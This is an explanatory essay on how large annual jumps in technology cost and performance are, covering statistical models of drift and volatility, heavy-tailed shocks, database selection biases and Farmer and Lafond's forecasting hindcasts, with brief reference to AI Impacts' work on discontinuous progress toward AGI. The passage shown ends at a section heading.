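# How large are year-to-year jumps in technology performance? The statistical evidence and what it implies for AI

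## How progress and jumps are measured in a technology's record

Many technologies get cheaper or more capable by a roughly constant percentage each year. The most famous example is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chemicals, solar panels and DNA sequencing also improve at roughly constant rates, though the rates differ widely. Researchers fit statistical models to records of this progress, mostly to forecast costs. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of that work at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking.

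A technology improves very little in some years and far more than its trend in a few others, and people who study AI want to know how unusual those large jumps are. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the small research group AI Impacts, collects sudden advances from the history of technology as evidence on whether AI will advance suddenly before it reaches human-level ability.

### Performance curves and logarithms

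A performance curve is a time series of a technology's unit cost, or of a measure of what the technology can do. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2024) is a typical example. It gives the average price of solar modules from 1975 to 2023, in constant dollars per watt of capacity, and combines three sources to cover that period.

Prices are an imperfect measure of technological progress. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, prefer unit costs but use prices where cost data are missing, which introduces a bias whenever firms' margins change. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, point out that a television set, unlike a kilowatt-hour of electricity, is not the same good from one decade to the next. The price of a set therefore misses much of the improvement in quality.

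Other curves track capability directly. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) use 1.74 million product records from the catalogues of two electronics distributors. For an attribute such as the clock speed of a memory chip, they take the 99th percentile of each year's products and plot the best value so far, so the curve can stay flat but never fall.

Analysts nearly always take the logarithm of the measure first. A steady percentage improvement then becomes a straight line, and a switch from watts to kilowatts moves the whole line up or down without changing the yearly differences. Logarithms also make gains and losses symmetric. If a price halves and then doubles, it returns to where it began, but the percentage changes are −50% and +100%. The changes in its natural logarithm are −0.693 and +0.693, which sum to zero.

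The log change is the difference between the natural logarithms of a measure's values in two successive years. Small log changes are close to percentage changes (a log change of −0.05 is a fall of about 5%), but the gap widens as changes get larger. Progress makes the log change negative for costs and positive for capabilities. *Benders Decomposition with Partial Non-Anticipativity Relaxation* (2026), a paper on planning for clean energy, divides the old cost by the new one but the new efficiency by the old one, so that improvement is positive in both cases. The base of the logarithm also varies. M'Hamdi and Jeong use base 10, and their threshold for a substantial advance, 0.10, is 0.23 in natural logarithms, or a gain of about 26%.

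### Drift and volatility

Two numbers summarise a performance curve. The drift, μ, is the average annual log change, and it is negative when a cost is falling. The volatility, K, is the standard deviation of the annual log changes, which measures how far a typical year's change is from the average.

If a product's price goes from 100 to 80, then 76, then 57, the log changes are −0.223, −0.051 and −0.288. Their average, −0.187, is the drift. The volatility is their standard deviation, 0.122, which is calculated by subtracting the drift from each change, squaring the results, adding them up, dividing by the number of changes less one and taking the square root.

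With y for the logarithm of the measure and m for the number of annual changes, the formulas are:

μ = (y_last − y_first) / m

K² = (sum of (log change − μ)²) / (m − 1)

The first formula uses only the first and last prices, 100 and 57 in the example, because the prices in between cancel when the changes are added together. An unusual first or last year therefore distorts the estimated drift more than an unusual year in the middle.

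For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimate a drift of −0.121 and a volatility of 0.153 from 41 years of data. This means the price falls by about 11% in an average year. Changes within one standard deviation of that average range from a 24% fall to a 3% rise, so a slight price increase in a given year is not unusual.

### A fixed trend or a random walk

The same drift can belong to two quite different processes. In the older approach, the trend is a fixed line and each year's measurement misses it by some amount:

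y_t = a + μt + e_t

Here a is the starting level and e_t is the deviation in year t. Each year's deviation is independent of the last, so deviations do not accumulate. Performance may be above or below the straight trend line in any given year, but it follows the line in the long run.

In a random walk with drift, each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Each year's change starts from the previous year's level, not from the trend line, so the shock n_t has a lasting effect. Applying the rule year after year gives y_t = y_0 + μt + (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_t), a straight line plus the sum of every shock so far. Because the shocks accumulate, forecasts get less certain the further ahead they reach, even for someone who knows μ and K exactly.

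Recent solar prices can be used to compare a fixed trend with a random walk. The average spot price of a module fell from $0.228 a watt at the end of 2022 to $0.118 a year later, TaiyangNews reported. If the 2022 price lay on a fixed trend line, the price should have risen back to that line, reaching about $0.16 by the end of 2025. If solar follows a random walk, the best guess is that the price would keep falling at its usual rate from the 2023 level, to about $0.093. The price at the end of 2025 was $0.09, according to an annual industry survey, ITRPV's *International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics* (2026).

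The match is partly luck, since the price had fallen to about $0.08 in between. It is also weak evidence about technology, because ITRPV attributes the 2024 fall to overcapacity and market conditions as well as technical development. At the end of 2025, factories could still make about twice as many modules as the industry shipped that year. Prices may partly recover if this excess capacity shrinks.

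Better evidence comes from studying many technologies at once. Farmer and Lafond ran hindcasts, which are forecasts made using only the data available at an earlier date and then compared with what happened. They report that the random walk gives better forecasts on average than the fixed trend, especially a few years ahead. Formal tests on single technologies are mostly impractical because many of the records have only 15 or 20 points.

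The simplest random walk also assumes that one year's shock does not help predict the next. If it does, the series has autocorrelation. When the autocorrelation is positive, a year of above-average progress tends to be followed by another. Some of this can be an artefact of averaging, because yearly figures are often averages over the year, and averaging a random walk makes successive changes positively correlated.

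### Tails and breaks

How surprising a big shock is depends on the distribution of shocks. The default is the Gaussian, or bell curve, and human height is the usual example. Heights cluster around the average, and no adult is three times as tall as a typical adult. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* contrasts height with the sizes of American cities, most of which are small while a few are vastly larger than the typical city. City sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a Gaussian with the same variance.

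*A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) mixes the two pictures and imagines a country where heights keep roughly their real average but follow a power law. The tail index, α, fixes how strange that country would be. In a power-law tail, the chance of exceeding x falls as x to the power of minus α, so doubling x divides the chance by 4 if α is 2 and by 16 if α is 4. With an α of 3 and 300 million inhabitants, most people would be well under a metre and a half tall and the tallest would probably stand several hundred metres high. A smaller α means a heavier tail. (Some authors quote the exponent for the probability of a particular value instead of the chance of exceeding it, and that exponent is larger by one.)

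Under a Gaussian distribution, doubling a threshold does not divide the chance of exceeding it by a constant factor. Going from one standard deviation to two divides that chance by about 7, while going from three to six divides it by more than a million.

The Student t distribution is a bell-shaped curve whose tails are between the Gaussian's and very heavy ones. Its tails grow heavier as a parameter called the degrees of freedom falls, and its tail index equals that parameter. If an archer's arrows scatter in a Gaussian pattern each day, tightly in calm air and widely in wind, the arrows pooled from many days will follow a Student t, given the right mix of weather.

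A t distribution with three degrees of freedom and a Gaussian with the same variance are hard to tell apart in years with moderate shocks. The chance of a shock more than two standard deviations to one side is about 1 in 49 for the t and 1 in 44 for the Gaussian, so such shocks are slightly less common under the heavy-tailed distribution. Beyond four standard deviations, the chance is about 1 in 320 for the t and 1 in 32,000 for the Gaussian. Shocks that large are rare under both distributions, so twenty years of data will seldom be enough to distinguish them.

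A Student t distribution in a paper on technology doesn't necessarily mean that progress is heavy-tailed. Analysts have to estimate K from a few years of data, and even if every shock is Gaussian, a forecast error divided by an estimated K follows a t distribution. Farmer and Lafond's t distribution arises this way. Heavy-tailed shocks are a separate assumption, which they tried in simulations with three and seven degrees of freedom.

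A structural break is a date at which the drift, volatility or level of a series changes in a way its earlier process does not explain. A heavy-tailed process, by contrast, can produce a rare, extreme value without the process itself changing. The cost of building coal-fired power plants, which fell for decades and began to rise around 1980, looks like a structural break. Farmer and Lafond also see several clear breaks in their data, but they do not model them, so the breaks affect their results only as larger forecast errors.

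### One jump in three units

A jump is an annual improvement much larger than the drift, and its surplus is the difference between the two. For example, if the price of solar modules halves in one year, the log change is −0.693. Drift alone would have produced a change of −0.121, so the surplus is 0.572 log units.

Dividing the surplus by the volatility, 0.153, gives a jump of about 3.7 standard deviations. Dividing it by the size of the drift, 0.121, gives 4.7 years of progress, meaning the price reached its new level nearly five years earlier than it otherwise would have. The real fall in 2023, a log change of −0.659, was a jump of 3.5 standard deviations, or 4.4 years of progress, though year-end spot prices are a rougher measure than the annual averages common in long records.

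Years of progress are the natural unit for asking how much warning a jump leaves. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress. One example it gives is a 2007 jump in computer chess worth a bit over five years. Taken literally, that definition also counts the progress expected in the year of the jump, which would make the solar halving 5.7 years instead of 4.7.

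The three units can disagree badly. Here is the same event, a halving of price in one year, for four technologies, with drifts and volatilities from Lafond and colleagues:

| Technology | Drift | Volatility | Surplus (log units) | Standard deviations | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.498 | 0.240 | 0.195 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Solar modules | −0.121 | 0.153 | 0.572 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
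| Geothermal electricity | −0.049 | 0.022 | 0.644 | 29 | 13 |
| Primary aluminium | −0.022 | 0.080 | 0.671 | 8.4 | 31 |

Halving in cost within a year is fairly ordinary for transistors. For aluminium, a halving equals more than twice as many years of progress as it does for geothermal electricity, because aluminium prices fell more slowly. But it equals far fewer standard deviations, because aluminium prices fell erratically while geothermal costs fell steadily.

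Very large counts of years need the same care. AI Impacts lists ten events worth more than a century of earlier progress in at least one metric. A century of progress is a factor of about 180,000 at solar's drift, but only nine at aluminium's. The unit is meaningless for coal, whose inflation-adjusted price has no long-run trend, because converting a jump into years would mean dividing by a rate close to zero.

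Even the solar figures are imprecise. Assuming independent shocks, 40 annual changes give the drift a standard error of about 0.024. Shifting the drift by that much in either direction makes the halving equivalent to anywhere from just under four to just over six years of progress. Including the halving in the baseline with the 40 earlier changes also makes it look smaller. The drift becomes −0.135 and the volatility 0.176, which reduces the halving to 3.2 standard deviations and 4.1 years of progress. Ending the baseline the year before the jump avoids this.

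### The question in dispute

Researchers who agree on how to measure a very large jump can still explain it differently. It may be noise, an unusually large Gaussian shock of the kind expected occasionally across dozens of technologies and hundreds of years. It may be a draw from a heavy-tailed distribution, where an unchanging process occasionally produces a year far outside the range of a short record. Or the process may change, with progress arriving in steps and breaks. M'Hamdi and Jeong found that 77.8% of the episodes of substantial advance in 29 electronic capabilities lasted a single year, which fits the third explanation, but independent yearly shocks would also produce mostly isolated big advances.

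## What the databases contain and what they leave out

Most statistical work on yearly progress uses one collection, the Performance Curve Database of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. Béla Nagy and his colleagues built it and put it online. The collection started small. *Patterns of technological evolution* (Farmer, 2009) tested forecasting rules on 17 series, including transistors, polyester fibre and gas pipelines.

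Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) drew on research articles, government reports and market research for the data on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They looked for data that used the same unit throughout, covered production as well as cost or price, and ran for at least ten years without a gap, and otherwise included whatever was available.

Many of the sources are studies of experience curves, which relate a product's unit cost to the total amount produced so far. They include earlier work by McDonald and Schrattenholzer, whose *Learning curves and technology assessment* (2002) summarizes each energy technology by a learning rate, the percentage improvement with each doubling of cumulative capacity. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that a database built from such studies is not a representative sample of technologies, though they know of no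 better source of comparable unit costs. Products with erratic costs fit experience curves poorly, and their curves are probably less likely to be published, so the database may well underrepresent irregular progress.

Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023) republishes the sample from Farmer and Lafond's study and was still online in March 2026, but none of the series goes beyond 2013. It is unclear whether the institute still maintains the original database.

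### From 66 technologies to 51

Farmer and Lafond added a few series to the database and removed near-duplicates, which left 66 technologies. They then ran a t-test on each technology's average log change and dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement at the 10% level. The remaining 53 records range in length from 8 years (sorbitol, a sweetener) to 79 (US milk), with a median of 15. Together they contain 949 annual changes.

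| Sector | Series before the test | Series after the test | Annual changes after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals and metals | 43 | 39 | 574 |
| Energy | 10 | 4 | 102 |
| Computer hardware | 4 | 4 | 104 |
| Consumer goods | 4 | 3 | 62 |
| Food | 4 | 2 | 95 |
| Genomics | 1 | 1 | 12 |

Chemicals and metals account for 60% of the annual changes. Much of the chemical data comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Those series cover a period of fast, fairly calm growth and end before the oil shock of 1973, which sharply raised the cost of the industry's main raw material.

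The test removed six of the ten energy series. Nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, was one of them, and crude oil was another.

Long series have an outsized influence on hindcasts. A forecast can start in almost any year and predict any later one, so the number of possible forecasts grows roughly with the square of a record's length. US milk accounts for 2,701 of the 8,212 forecasts that Farmer and Lafond could make from five past changes at a time, and still accounts for a fifth when they limit forecasts to 20 years ahead. Lafond and colleagues kept the milk series, although they say they avoided very long series partly for this reason.

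Their own sample has 51 of the 53 technologies because they wanted to predict costs from cumulative production. They dropped electric ranges, whose production did not grow, and DNA sequencing, for which they had no production data. These exclusions had nothing to do with jumps, but they removed the technology with the largest typical swings. DNA sequencing has a volatility of 0.83, and the next highest, for DRAM memory chips, is 0.38.

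### Collections with other selection rules

Heebyung Koh, Christopher Magee and their colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have compiled records of technology performance, such as how much energy a battery stores per kilogram. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (2016) covers 28 technology domains and various designs within them. It screens data quality partly by r², the share of the variation in log performance that a straight line over time explains, and all 28 domains pass. Perfectly steady progress has an r² of 1, but a long record that is flat except for one jump halfway through has an r² of only about 0.75, so this kind of screening favors steady progress over step-like progress.

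The marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis chose markets first, then followed the main technologies competing in each. Their 2005 study, which M'Hamdi and Jeong cite as evidence that technologies improve in steps, covered 14 technologies in four markets. Sood and other colleagues later expanded the approach to 25 technologies and 804 technology-years, or about 32 years per technology. This approach can include technologies that lost to their rivals, which a collection of successful cost declines is likely to miss.

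M'Hamdi and Jeong's catalogues are far larger but cover only electronic components. They started with 907 pairs of a product type and an attribute, such as the clock speed of memory chips. They required at least 1,000 product records for the type, 320 values for the attribute and a total change of at least 0.15 in base-10 logarithms, or about 41%. After reviewing what the attributes meant and setting aside two faulty ones, they kept 204 capabilities. The rule on total change excludes capabilities that changed little, which makes advances look more common than they are across all components. A capability can also meet the rule with a single large jump.

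The catalogue data have gaps too. The researchers use a year only if it has at least 40 values for the attribute, and they measure each gain from the previous usable year. If a year is missing, two years of progress can appear as a single advance.

AI Impacts deliberately searched for cases of discontinuous progress. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, it collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. It then chose metrics that seemed likely to contain a discontinuity and had easily accessible data. Around fifty of the suggested trends have not been fully examined.

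The group says that its cases are probably heavily skewed towards large jumps, although it left out contrived metrics that it expected to have many of them. Its collection can therefore show that large jumps happen, and in what circumstances, but not how often, because nobody knows how many metrics have no large jump for each one that does.

When AI Impacts converts a jump into years of progress, it subtracts the years that have passed since the last record. In its example, a metric that had grown by two units a year stood at 600 five years ago and now reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, or a discontinuity of 95 years. The group's researchers also judge where each trend begins, and they start a new, faster trend only after two fast points in a row. If progress permanently speeds up, the first fast points may therefore count as jumps.

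*Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) studies adoption instead of cost or performance. Its 120 series include the length of US railway track and the spread of dishwashers. Many technologies spread slowly, then quickly, and then level off, in an S-shaped curve. A subsidy or a war can cause a jump in adoption without a jump in the technology itself.

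*A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort 2026), a doctoral thesis, narrows 1,362 series to 120. It cuts off any final decline in a series, then removes 404 series with fewer than ten data points, 501 that cover too little of the S-curve, and 302 that duplicate others. It also removes 34 that do not measure a technology, show no clear levelling off or have poor data, and one that closely tracks another series.

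Series that behaved erratically were treated as poor data. Those for hospital beds and cheques, for instance, were excluded because of sudden jumps. Wagenvoort also deleted nine individual data points, including three from wartime bauxite mining. These choices make sense for fitting smooth curves, but they make the data much less useful for studying jumps.

The quality screen's effect on the tails is hard to isolate. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and is zero for a Gaussian. For deviations from the fitted curves, it falls from 2.9 across 457 series to 1.7 across the final 120. Most of the series removed between those stages were duplicates, so the quality screen may explain only part of the fall. Wagenvoort plots the deviations before and after the screen and finds them nearly identical, but the plot shows only the middle 95% of values, which would exclude the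 largest jumps.

### How each bias changes the tail

Nagy and colleagues argue that including many independent series helps make any biases in the database random instead of systematic. This works for copying errors, but not for practices that distort most series in the same direction.

**Annual averaging** makes sudden jumps look smaller. Suppose a price of 100 halves on 1 July and is otherwise constant. Year-end prices show one log change of −0.693. The yearly averages are 100, 75 and 50, which give log changes of −0.288 and −0.405. With solar's drift and volatility, averaging turns one jump of 3.7 standard deviations into two, of 1.1 and 1.9.

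Averaging also creates autocorrelation, as Farmer and Lafond note, citing a 1960 result by the economist Holbrook Working. A mid-year shock affects prices for part of that year and all of the next, so it contributes to two successive changes in the yearly average. If prices follow a random walk with independent shocks throughout the year, successive changes in yearly averages have a correlation of about 0.25. Their variance is two-thirds that of year-end changes, so their volatility is about 18% lower.

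That is close to the autocorrelation of about 0.24 implied by Farmer and Lafond's average estimate across individual technologies, so averaging alone could account for nearly all of it. The value that best matches their forecast errors implies an autocorrelation of 0.45, which is more than averaging can explain.

For heavy-tailed shocks, the effect of averaging depends on the unit. Averaging splits each shock between two yearly changes, with a share w in one and 1 − w in the other, where w is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In a power-law tail with exponent α, shrinking a shock to a fraction w of its size multiplies its chance of exceeding a high threshold by w^α. The mean of that factor is 1/(α + 1), and each shock has two chances to exceed the threshold, so averaging multiplies the number of large changes by about 2/(α + 1).

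With an α of 3, averaging halves the number of changes larger than a given size in log units. But it also lowers the volatility, so the number larger than a given multiple of the standard deviation falls by only about 8%. The tail index does not change. Averaging therefore has a large effect on estimates of the chance that a price will halve, and a much smaller effect on tests of whether the distribution is Gaussian.

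The DNA sequencing data are not smoothed in this way, because Farmer and Lafond used the cost in a single month of each year. That choice may explain part of the technology's unusually high volatility.

**Using prices in place of costs** usually makes the tail heavier, because changes in profit margins add to changes in cost. Suppose a firm's costs fall by 10% a year, but it holds its price for two years and then cuts it in the third to restore its old margin. Its costs have three equal log changes of −0.105, while its price has two changes of zero and one of −0.316. Over a long period, the price data give about the right average yearly change, but they show jumps where costs fell steadily.

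Price swings can also hide later jumps by raising the estimated volatility. Solar prices were far above their trend in the 2000s, partly because materials became more expensive, and Farmer and Lafond say this made their estimate of future variance fairly large. The trend itself also depends on the data source. Farmer shows two published data sets for solar modules, one in which costs fall by 26% with each doubling of production and another in which they fall by 17%.

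**Prices unadjusted for quality** mostly hide jumps, as with the television sets mentioned earlier, and a better model that costs more looks like a step backwards. Farmer and Lafond say that adjusting all their data for quality would take a prohibitive amount of work, and that dropping every questionable series would leave little data. The error can also go the other way. Making power stations cleaner and safer raises the recorded cost of electricity, even though buyers and their neighbours benefit.

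Failed technologies are often missing from the databases, because a technology that became more expensive and disappeared is unlikely to have a ten-year record. Wagenvoort says the diffusion data also favour successful technologies. This selection most clearly underrepresents unfavourable changes. Its effect on favourable jumps is less certain. Some technologies succeeded because of a lucky breakthrough, so looking only at successes may overstate how often an average project has such breakthroughs.

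Records can also begin after the fastest progress. According to Farmer and Lafond, solar module prices fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Their statistical record starts in 1980, and prices fell by roughly 10% a year from then on, or a factor of about 32 by 2013. Prices must therefore have fallen by a factor of roughly 70 in the earlier 24 years, or about 16% a year. If young technologies jump more often, a database that starts after they reach the market will understate how common large jumps are.

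**The significance filter** removes the most extreme kind of jump, in which a technology's cost falls in one year and stays the same in every other. If the fall is J log units and the record has m annual changes, the average fall is J/m. The standard deviation is J/√m, so the standard error of the average is also J/m, and the test statistic is 1 whatever the size of the jump. Passing the 10% test requires a statistic of about 1.35 for a 15-year record, and at least 1.28 for a record of any length. Even a thousandfold fall in a single year would therefore fail, although two equal falls in separate years would pass.

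Real records are rarely that extreme, but the filter still favours steady improvement. With 15 years of data, a series passes only if its volatility is less than about 2.8 times the size of its drift. US corn, with a drift of −0.02 and a volatility of 0.17, failed even with 34 years of data. The filter also contributes to the correlation between high volatility and fast improvement in the sample, because an erratic series has to improve quickly to pass.

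A short series limits how unusual a jump can look. When the average and standard deviation are calculated from all m changes, including the jump, no change can be more than (m − 1)/√m standard deviations from the average, because a bigger jump also raises the standard deviation. The limit is about 3.5 for a 15-year record (14 changes) and 2.3 for the 8 years of sorbitol data (7 changes).

Estimating volatility only from earlier years removes the ceiling, but an estimate based on five changes is so unreliable that some ordinary shocks will look enormous. Farmer and Lafond's Student t distribution allows for this unreliability. Pooling the technologies also helps, but there are still only 949 changes, so an event with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 would appear about once in the sample, and quite possibly not at all.

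Whether a database records **average cost or best performance** can determine whether an invention appears as a gradual improvement or a jump. Suppose a new process halves the cost of making a chemical, and its share of production rises from 10% in the first year to 30%, 60% and then 100%. The lowest cost achieved by any producer halves in the first year. The industry's average cost falls by 5% that year, and its largest yearly fall is 29%, in the fourth year.

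Most Santa Fe series track costs or prices across an industry, which smooths out jumps at the frontier. AI Impacts records the best performance it can confirm at each date. M'Hamdi and Jeong use a running best, so after an unusually good year a capability stays flat until later products exceed that year's level, which makes progress look more like a series of steps. A count of jumps in best performance is therefore weak evidence of how often average costs jump, even within the same technology.

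## The view that jumps are ordinary noise around a steady trend

J. Doyne Farmer, François Lafond and their colleagues at Oxford treat a technology's record as a steady trend plus random shocks. Every good or bad year has its own causes, such as a new process or a shortage of materials, but together these causes act like noise, and a forecaster can estimate its size from past data. On this view, a large jump is a large shock and does not require a change in the underlying process. The main evidence is that forecasts based on this assumption have errors about as large as the assumption implies.

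### Six laws and a fixed trend

In 2013, Nagy and colleagues compared six laws that earlier researchers had proposed for how costs fall. Under Moore's law, in its general form, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft, cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. The third law adds a one-year lag to Wright's, and the fourth uses annual rather than cumulative production. The fifth combines cumulative and annual production, and the sixth combines cumulative production and time.

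The researchers ran hindcasts on 62 technologies, fitting each law to all the data before a given starting year. The law that combines time and cumulative production fitted past data well but gave large, erratic forecast errors, so they dropped it. The other five laws produced 37,745 forecast errors.

They measured forecast error as the absolute difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. They found that the square root of this error grows roughly in a straight line, starting between 0.16 and 0.19 and rising by about 0.025 a year. If the logarithms are in base 10, as in the paper's plot of errors, a typical forecast is off by about 10% after one year, by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and by a factor of three after twenty.

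Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Differences between technologies were about ten times larger than differences between laws, but the technologies still appeared to come from one population. When the researchers let each technology have its own initial error and rate of error growth, 61 of the 62 fell inside the region that should contain 95% of them. This supports using experience with many technologies to estimate the likely error of a forecast for one of them.

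These forecasts all used fixed trends, which can give odd results at short range. Solar power had recently become more expensive when Nagy and colleagues forecast its cost from data up to 2009. Their forecast therefore begins with a sharp one-year drop, from the latest cost back down to the trend line. They mention that a forecast could instead start from the latest value, as a random walk does, but they kept fixed trends to match how earlier researchers had stated the laws and because the errors were more stable.

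Farmer and Lafond switched to the random walk partly because it gave better short-term forecasts. They also note that the 2013 study needed ad hoc assumptions to combine errors from different horizons. With a random walk, they could instead calculate how large the errors should be.

### How large the errors should be

Suppose a forecaster in year t wants to know a technology's cost τ years later. She estimates the drift as μ̂, the average of the last m annual changes, and extends it from the latest value:

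forecast = y_t + μ̂τ

If the cost follows a random walk with drift, its actual value will be:

outcome = y_t + μτ + (n_(t+1) + … + n_(t+τ))

Subtracting the forecast from the outcome removes the starting value and leaves two sources of error:

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (n_(t+1) + … + n_(t+τ))

The part in brackets on the right is the sum of the future shocks. Each shock has variance K², and the variances of independent shocks add up, so τ years of shocks contribute a variance of τK².

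The other part comes from the error in the estimated drift. An average of m independent changes has variance K²/m. The forecaster repeats the same error in each of the τ years, which multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ², so this part contributes τ²K²/m. It depends only on past shocks, which are independent of future ones, so the two variances add up:

variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

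Future shocks partly cancel out, but an error in the estimated drift pushes the forecast in the same direction every year. The two contribute equally to forecast error when the forecast horizon is as long as the period the data cover (τ = m). At longer horizons, the drift error contributes more.

The table applies the formula to solar modules, using a volatility of 0.153. The typical error is one standard deviation, expressed as the factor by which the price differs from the forecast.

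| Years ahead | Variance from shocks (in K²) | Variance from drift, 5 past changes (in K²) | Typical error, 5 past changes | Typical error, 40 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.62 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Extra data barely improve a forecast one year ahead, because nearly all the error comes from a shock that has not happened yet. For a forecast twenty years ahead, extra data halve the typical error factor.

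### One distribution for every technology

The formula uses the true volatility, K. If shocks are Gaussian, dividing the error by K√(τ + τ²/m) gives a Gaussian variable with a standard deviation of one. But K is unknown, so a forecaster has to use an estimate, K̂, from the same m changes.

The uncertainty in K̂ has a known form. For Gaussian shocks, (m − 1)K̂²/K² follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The number is m − 1 because the deviations from an average must add up to zero, so once m − 1 of them are known, so is the last. Dividing a standard Gaussian variable by the square root of an independent chi-squared variable over its degrees of freedom gives a Student t distribution. The unknown K cancels out, which leaves:

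error / (K̂√(τ + τ²/m)) follows a Student t with m − 1 degrees of freedom

With five past changes, the t distribution has four degrees of freedom and a variance of (m − 1)/(m − 3) = 2. Uncertainty about the volatility therefore doubles the average squared error on this scale.

The right-hand side of this result is the same for every technology and horizon, so researchers can pool errors across both. For example, milk has a volatility of 0.023 and DRAM memory chips have a volatility of 0.383. A one-year error of 0.03 log units for milk is as surprising as an error of 0.5 for DRAM, because both are about 1.3 times the volatility. Each technology still has its own drift and volatility, but records too short to test alone can be included in a test of the whole group.

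The same result shows how easily a short record can make a year look extraordinary. If a technology's drift and volatility are known exactly, the chance that it improves by four standard deviations more than its drift in one year is about 1 in 32,000. If both are estimated from five earlier changes, the chance is about 1 in 92. Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies allow 684 one-year forecasts of this kind, so even independent Gaussian shocks should produce about seven such jumps.

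Longer records make this explanation less plausible. The 2023 fall in solar prices was a jump of 3.5 standard deviations relative to 40 earlier changes. Under the t distribution, an improvement that large has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of occurring in a given year. Someone who followed 50 technologies for 30 years should expect to see about one, so a single case like solar's is weak evidence against ordinary noise.

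### Shocks that carry over

Farmer and Lafond extend the model to allow for autocorrelation by letting part of each shock carry over into the next year:

y_t − y_(t−1) = μ + v_t + θv_(t−1)

Here v_t is a new Gaussian shock with variance σ², and θ is the share of each shock that carries over to the next year's change. If θ is 0.63, a shock that lowers the log cost by 0.10 this year lowers it by another 0.063 next year and does not affect later yearly changes. The variance of a yearly change is K² = (1 + θ²)σ².

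When θ is positive, a jump suggests that fast progress will continue rather than reverse. If solar prices halve in a year, the fall exceeds the trend by 0.572 log units. Based on that alone, the expected surplus over the trend the next year is about 0.26 if θ is 0.63, or 0.13 if θ is 0.25. Some of this carry-over may be an artefact of annual averaging.

Farmer and Lafond still forecast as if shocks were independent, because a few changes are not enough to estimate θ for each technology. They calculate how large the errors of these simple forecasts should be if shocks actually carry over. The variance is σ²A*, where:

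A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)

For long records and long horizons, carry-over multiplies the variance by roughly (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), an approximation that Lafond and colleagues give in their later study. This is because each shock eventually moves the cost by 1 + θ times its original size, while the yearly volatility is only √(1 + θ²) times that of the original shocks. If θ is zero, the factor is 1 and the earlier formula applies. The factor is about 1.5 if θ is 0.25 and 1.9 if θ is 0.63.

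The scaled errors still approximately follow a Student t, but the approximation is poor with only five past changes. When shocks carry over, successive changes resemble each other, so a short record understates how much a technology's progress varies. With a θ of 0.63, the variance estimated from five changes is on average 18% too low. Farmer and Lafond therefore used simulations for their tests.

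### The pooled hindcast

Farmer and Lafond estimated drift and volatility from every run of five successive changes in the 53 technologies, then forecast each later year up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts. They chose such a short window to maximize the number of forecasts rather than their accuracy.

They estimated θ in two ways. First, they estimated it separately for each technology, and the results varied widely. They excluded eight estimates that were close to 1 or −1, which suggests that the estimation had failed. The remaining 45 had an average of 0.25, weighted by the number of forecasts, and 35 of them were positive. Second, they looked for the value of θ that makes simulated forecast errors as large as the real ones, and found 0.63.

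The forecasts are far from independent, because many share the same past data or cover the same future years. To allow for this, the researchers simulated 10,000 artificial data sets for each value of θ, with the same record lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real one. They ran the same hindcasts on each and measured how far the distribution of scaled errors was from the Student t. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets whose errors were further from the Student t than those of the real data.

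With θ set to 0.63, three measures of this distance gave p-values of 0.16 to 0.21, so the real errors are consistent with the model. With θ at 0.25, the p-values fell between 0.001 and 0.011, low enough to reject that value. The data reject a θ of zero even more strongly, since it predicts average squared errors only about half as large as the real ones.

The errors also grow with the horizon as the formula predicts. With θ at 0.63, the model matches the average squared error well from 3 to 20 years ahead. If shocks stayed correlated over many years, or if drifts often changed, long-range errors should have grown faster. Farmer and Lafond conclude that the structural breaks in their data are not large or common enough to make costs unpredictable.

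This is good evidence about the typical size of forecast errors, but the acceptance of θ = 0.63 is weaker evidence than the p-values suggest, because the researchers chose that value to match the same errors. They point out that a single value could have failed to fit all 20 horizons at once. Still, a θ of 0.63 may partly compensate for something the model leaves out. When they used carry-over to make the forecasts, the best θ was 0.26 one year ahead, 0.40 two years ahead and 0.66 ten years ahead, and the forecasts improved by only a few percent even at one year. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that one purpose of this noise term is to increase the predicted errors until they match the real ones.

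The hindcast is also less informative about single-year jumps than its size suggests, because only 684 of its 6,391 forecasts (11%) are for one year ahead. Errors in the other forecasts mostly combine several shocks, and a sum of many shocks can look nearly Gaussian even if the individual shocks do not. The real one-year errors are larger than the model predicts, at the edge of the range that contains 95% of the simulations. Heavy-tailed shocks are one possible reason, since they increased errors mostly at short horizons in Farmer and Lafond's simulations.

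### Whether the trends stay constant

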